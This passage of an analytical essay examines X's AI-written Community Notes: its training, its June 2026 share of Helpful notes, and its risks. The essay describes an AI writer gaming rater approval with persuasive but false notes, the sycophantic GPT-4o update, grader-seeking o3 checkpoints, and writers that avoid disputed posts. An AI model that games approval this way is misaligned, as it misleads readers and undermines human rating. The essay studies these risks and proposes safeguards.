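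According to Miller and colleagues, CN Grok's training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They do not name the training method, the reward or the amount of data, and they do not mention training on tags or written suggestions. The model may have learned from predicted ratings, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, or it may have imitated notes that became Helpful. Miller and two of his co-authors also helped write the 2025 proposal, which makes a connection likely but does not show which method was used.

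The rest of the system is much more open. X has released the code under a free licence, including the training code for the Deletion Model and the model that chooses posts, and the prompts for the writers and filters. An outside developer could rebuild much of it, but the published description is not enough to reproduce CN Grok.

It is also unclear how much the special training improved the notes. X could measure this fairly easily, because the system is allowed to submit a note from ordinary Grok 4.20 alongside the one from CN Grok on a random 10% of posts. The same raters could compare the two, much as they compared AI and human notes in Li and Bakker's study. Miller and colleagues give no results from these pairs.

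### Results in June 2026

Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the Community Writer had the following shares of activity on Community Notes.

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes that became Helpful | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings received | 22% |

On these figures, the Community Writer produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Early deletion accounts for some of this difference, because a withdrawn note stops collecting ratings. A human writer who deleted weak notes as quickly would also have more Helpful notes per rating, even if their writing didn't improve.

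The Community Writer also did better than other AI writers at getting notes to Helpful status, among notes that had enough ratings or that their writers had deleted. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.037). The comparison may understate the Community Writer's advantage, because other AI writers took 95% of their posts from the two smallest feeds, where misleading posts are easier to find. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this or for cost.

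Miller and his co-authors evaluated their own system, but outsiders using X's public data got similar results. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* has shown an AI share of Helpful notes of 53.6%, down from a peak of about 59% in May 2026. Purnell calculated that between September 2025 and March 2026, AI notes used about 304 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes.

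Outsiders took longer to learn who ran the AI note writers. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X that month, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Some of the AI accounts in Purnell's data may therefore also belong to X. If so, that study is an independent analysis that partly covers the same writer.

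The best independent comparison for the training is Li and Bakker's note writer, which used ordinary language models not trained on ratings. Raters still rated its notes slightly higher than human notes on the same posts. So a developer can get good ratings with search, careful prompts and a few filters. Training on feedback may improve ratings further, but no published result isolates how much.

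X's strongest evidence of a benefit to readers is that the number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. If the Community Writer still had a 52% share at the end of that year, all other writers combined were producing about 11% fewer Helpful notes than people had produced before. Most of the AI notes would then be additional, though some may have displaced the work of human writers.

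### What a writer learns from approval

Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive but false. A false note can win approval from both sides if it sounds neutral and cites respectable pages. This risk grows as models get better at gathering evidence for whatever they have written.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ratings from its users. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had scored well in trials with users. Some expert testers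 gave a better warning by saying that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

Community Notes has some protection against flattery. ChatGPT users rate answers written for them, so agreeing with the user is an easy way to earn approval. A note that flatters the left will lose raters on the right, whose support it also needs. But a note writer can still use tricks that work on both sides, such as exact figures, a confident tone and a link to a well-known site that few raters will open.

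A model may also learn to pursue its grader's approval more directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. A note writer with this tendency could keep the old figure even though it has learned that Elm Street has reopened, because it predicts that raters will prefer that figure. Nobody has published such a test of CN Grok, and outsiders don't know its reward, so they can't say how likely the problem is.

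Li and colleagues also expected that a simple version of their method would risk producing bland notes, because the writer might settle on one inoffensive style and stop trying others. A dull style seems a minor problem in a short factual note, but dull content would be worse. For example, "Several of the city's libraries remain open" is true and unlikely to annoy anyone, but it leaves out that 12 of the 14 are open. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that take a new approach, although this could encourage odd notes as easily as useful ones.

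A writer can also raise its success rate by avoiding disputed topics, and X's system encourages this. The model that chooses posts for the Community Writer learns from whether past posts received a Helpful note, so it would treat the false vote count in Los Angeles, which never got one, as a post to skip. X's limits on AI writers also encourage avoidance. A writer may publish 50 notes a day if its Helpful notes, minus its Not Helpful ones, make up 10% of its total, and 500 a day if they make up 20%. A developer who works mainly on disputed elections will find it hard to reach the higher limit. Avoidance seems to me more likely than deliberate deception, and it is harder to detect because raters can't criticise a note that was never written.

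### Tired raters

AI writers can produce far more notes than people can rate. Purnell estimates that contributors spent about 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings they effectively needed to become Helpful. Overworking raters would also make their ratings less useful for training, since a model trained on hurried ratings learns to write notes that look good at a glance.

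The Community Writer's filters and early deletions are a sensible response. Li and colleagues suggest that X could also group near-identical notes and show raters only a few different ones, or reuse an approved note when the same claim appears again. Reuse would save the most work, but it needs care with claims that go out of date. A note approved in February that said 11 libraries were open would be wrong by the end of March.

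People may also lose interest if machines do most of the writing. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that found requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell after X introduced Grok, relative to the trend over the previous three months. Three months is a short baseline, and the paper concerns the chatbot rather than AI note writers. In Purnell's later data, people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew quickly. There is no sign of a collapse so far, though people could be putting less effort into rating notes even while the number written holds steady.

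### How far human control helps

The main reply to these worries is that people still decide which notes X shows. Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes, citing their growing number. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes written during Donald Trump's second term that called him a private citizen or gave 2021 as the end of his presidency. Raters did not approve them.

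Errors in AI-written notes can spread even though humans control which notes X shows. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note stating that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and the note never reached Helpful status, but contributors could see the proposal, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The error probably didn't result from training for approval, but a more persuasive false draft could spread further.

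Raters make the final check on notes, and the reward is also modeled on their judgments. If training teaches an AI writer which errors raters overlook, its notes will contain more of those errors. Approval rates would then rise while accuracy fell, and X's figures for June would look the same whether or not this was happening. Competition between writers doesn't solve this, because they all compete for the same raters' approval.

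Better tools for raters could make the check stronger. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that the rater judges an argument about the evidence instead of starting from nothing. On the library note, the attacking AI might find the council's March notice, but only if the notice is machine-accessible. DiResta, who built an AI writer for election rumours, found that many state and local government sites block automated access and that officials often post explanations on social networks the bot can't read. A local resident could read the notice in a minute, so there is a practical reason to keep asking people for written corrections.

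X also needs a measure of accuracy that plays no part in training. The study that found nearly all of a sample of COVID-19 notes accurate predates AI writers. Every few months, fact-checkers could grade a random sample of AI notes rated Helpful, without knowing who wrote them, and X could keep those grades out of the reward. If raters kept approving the notes but the grades fell, the writer would be learning to please raters at the expense of accuracy.
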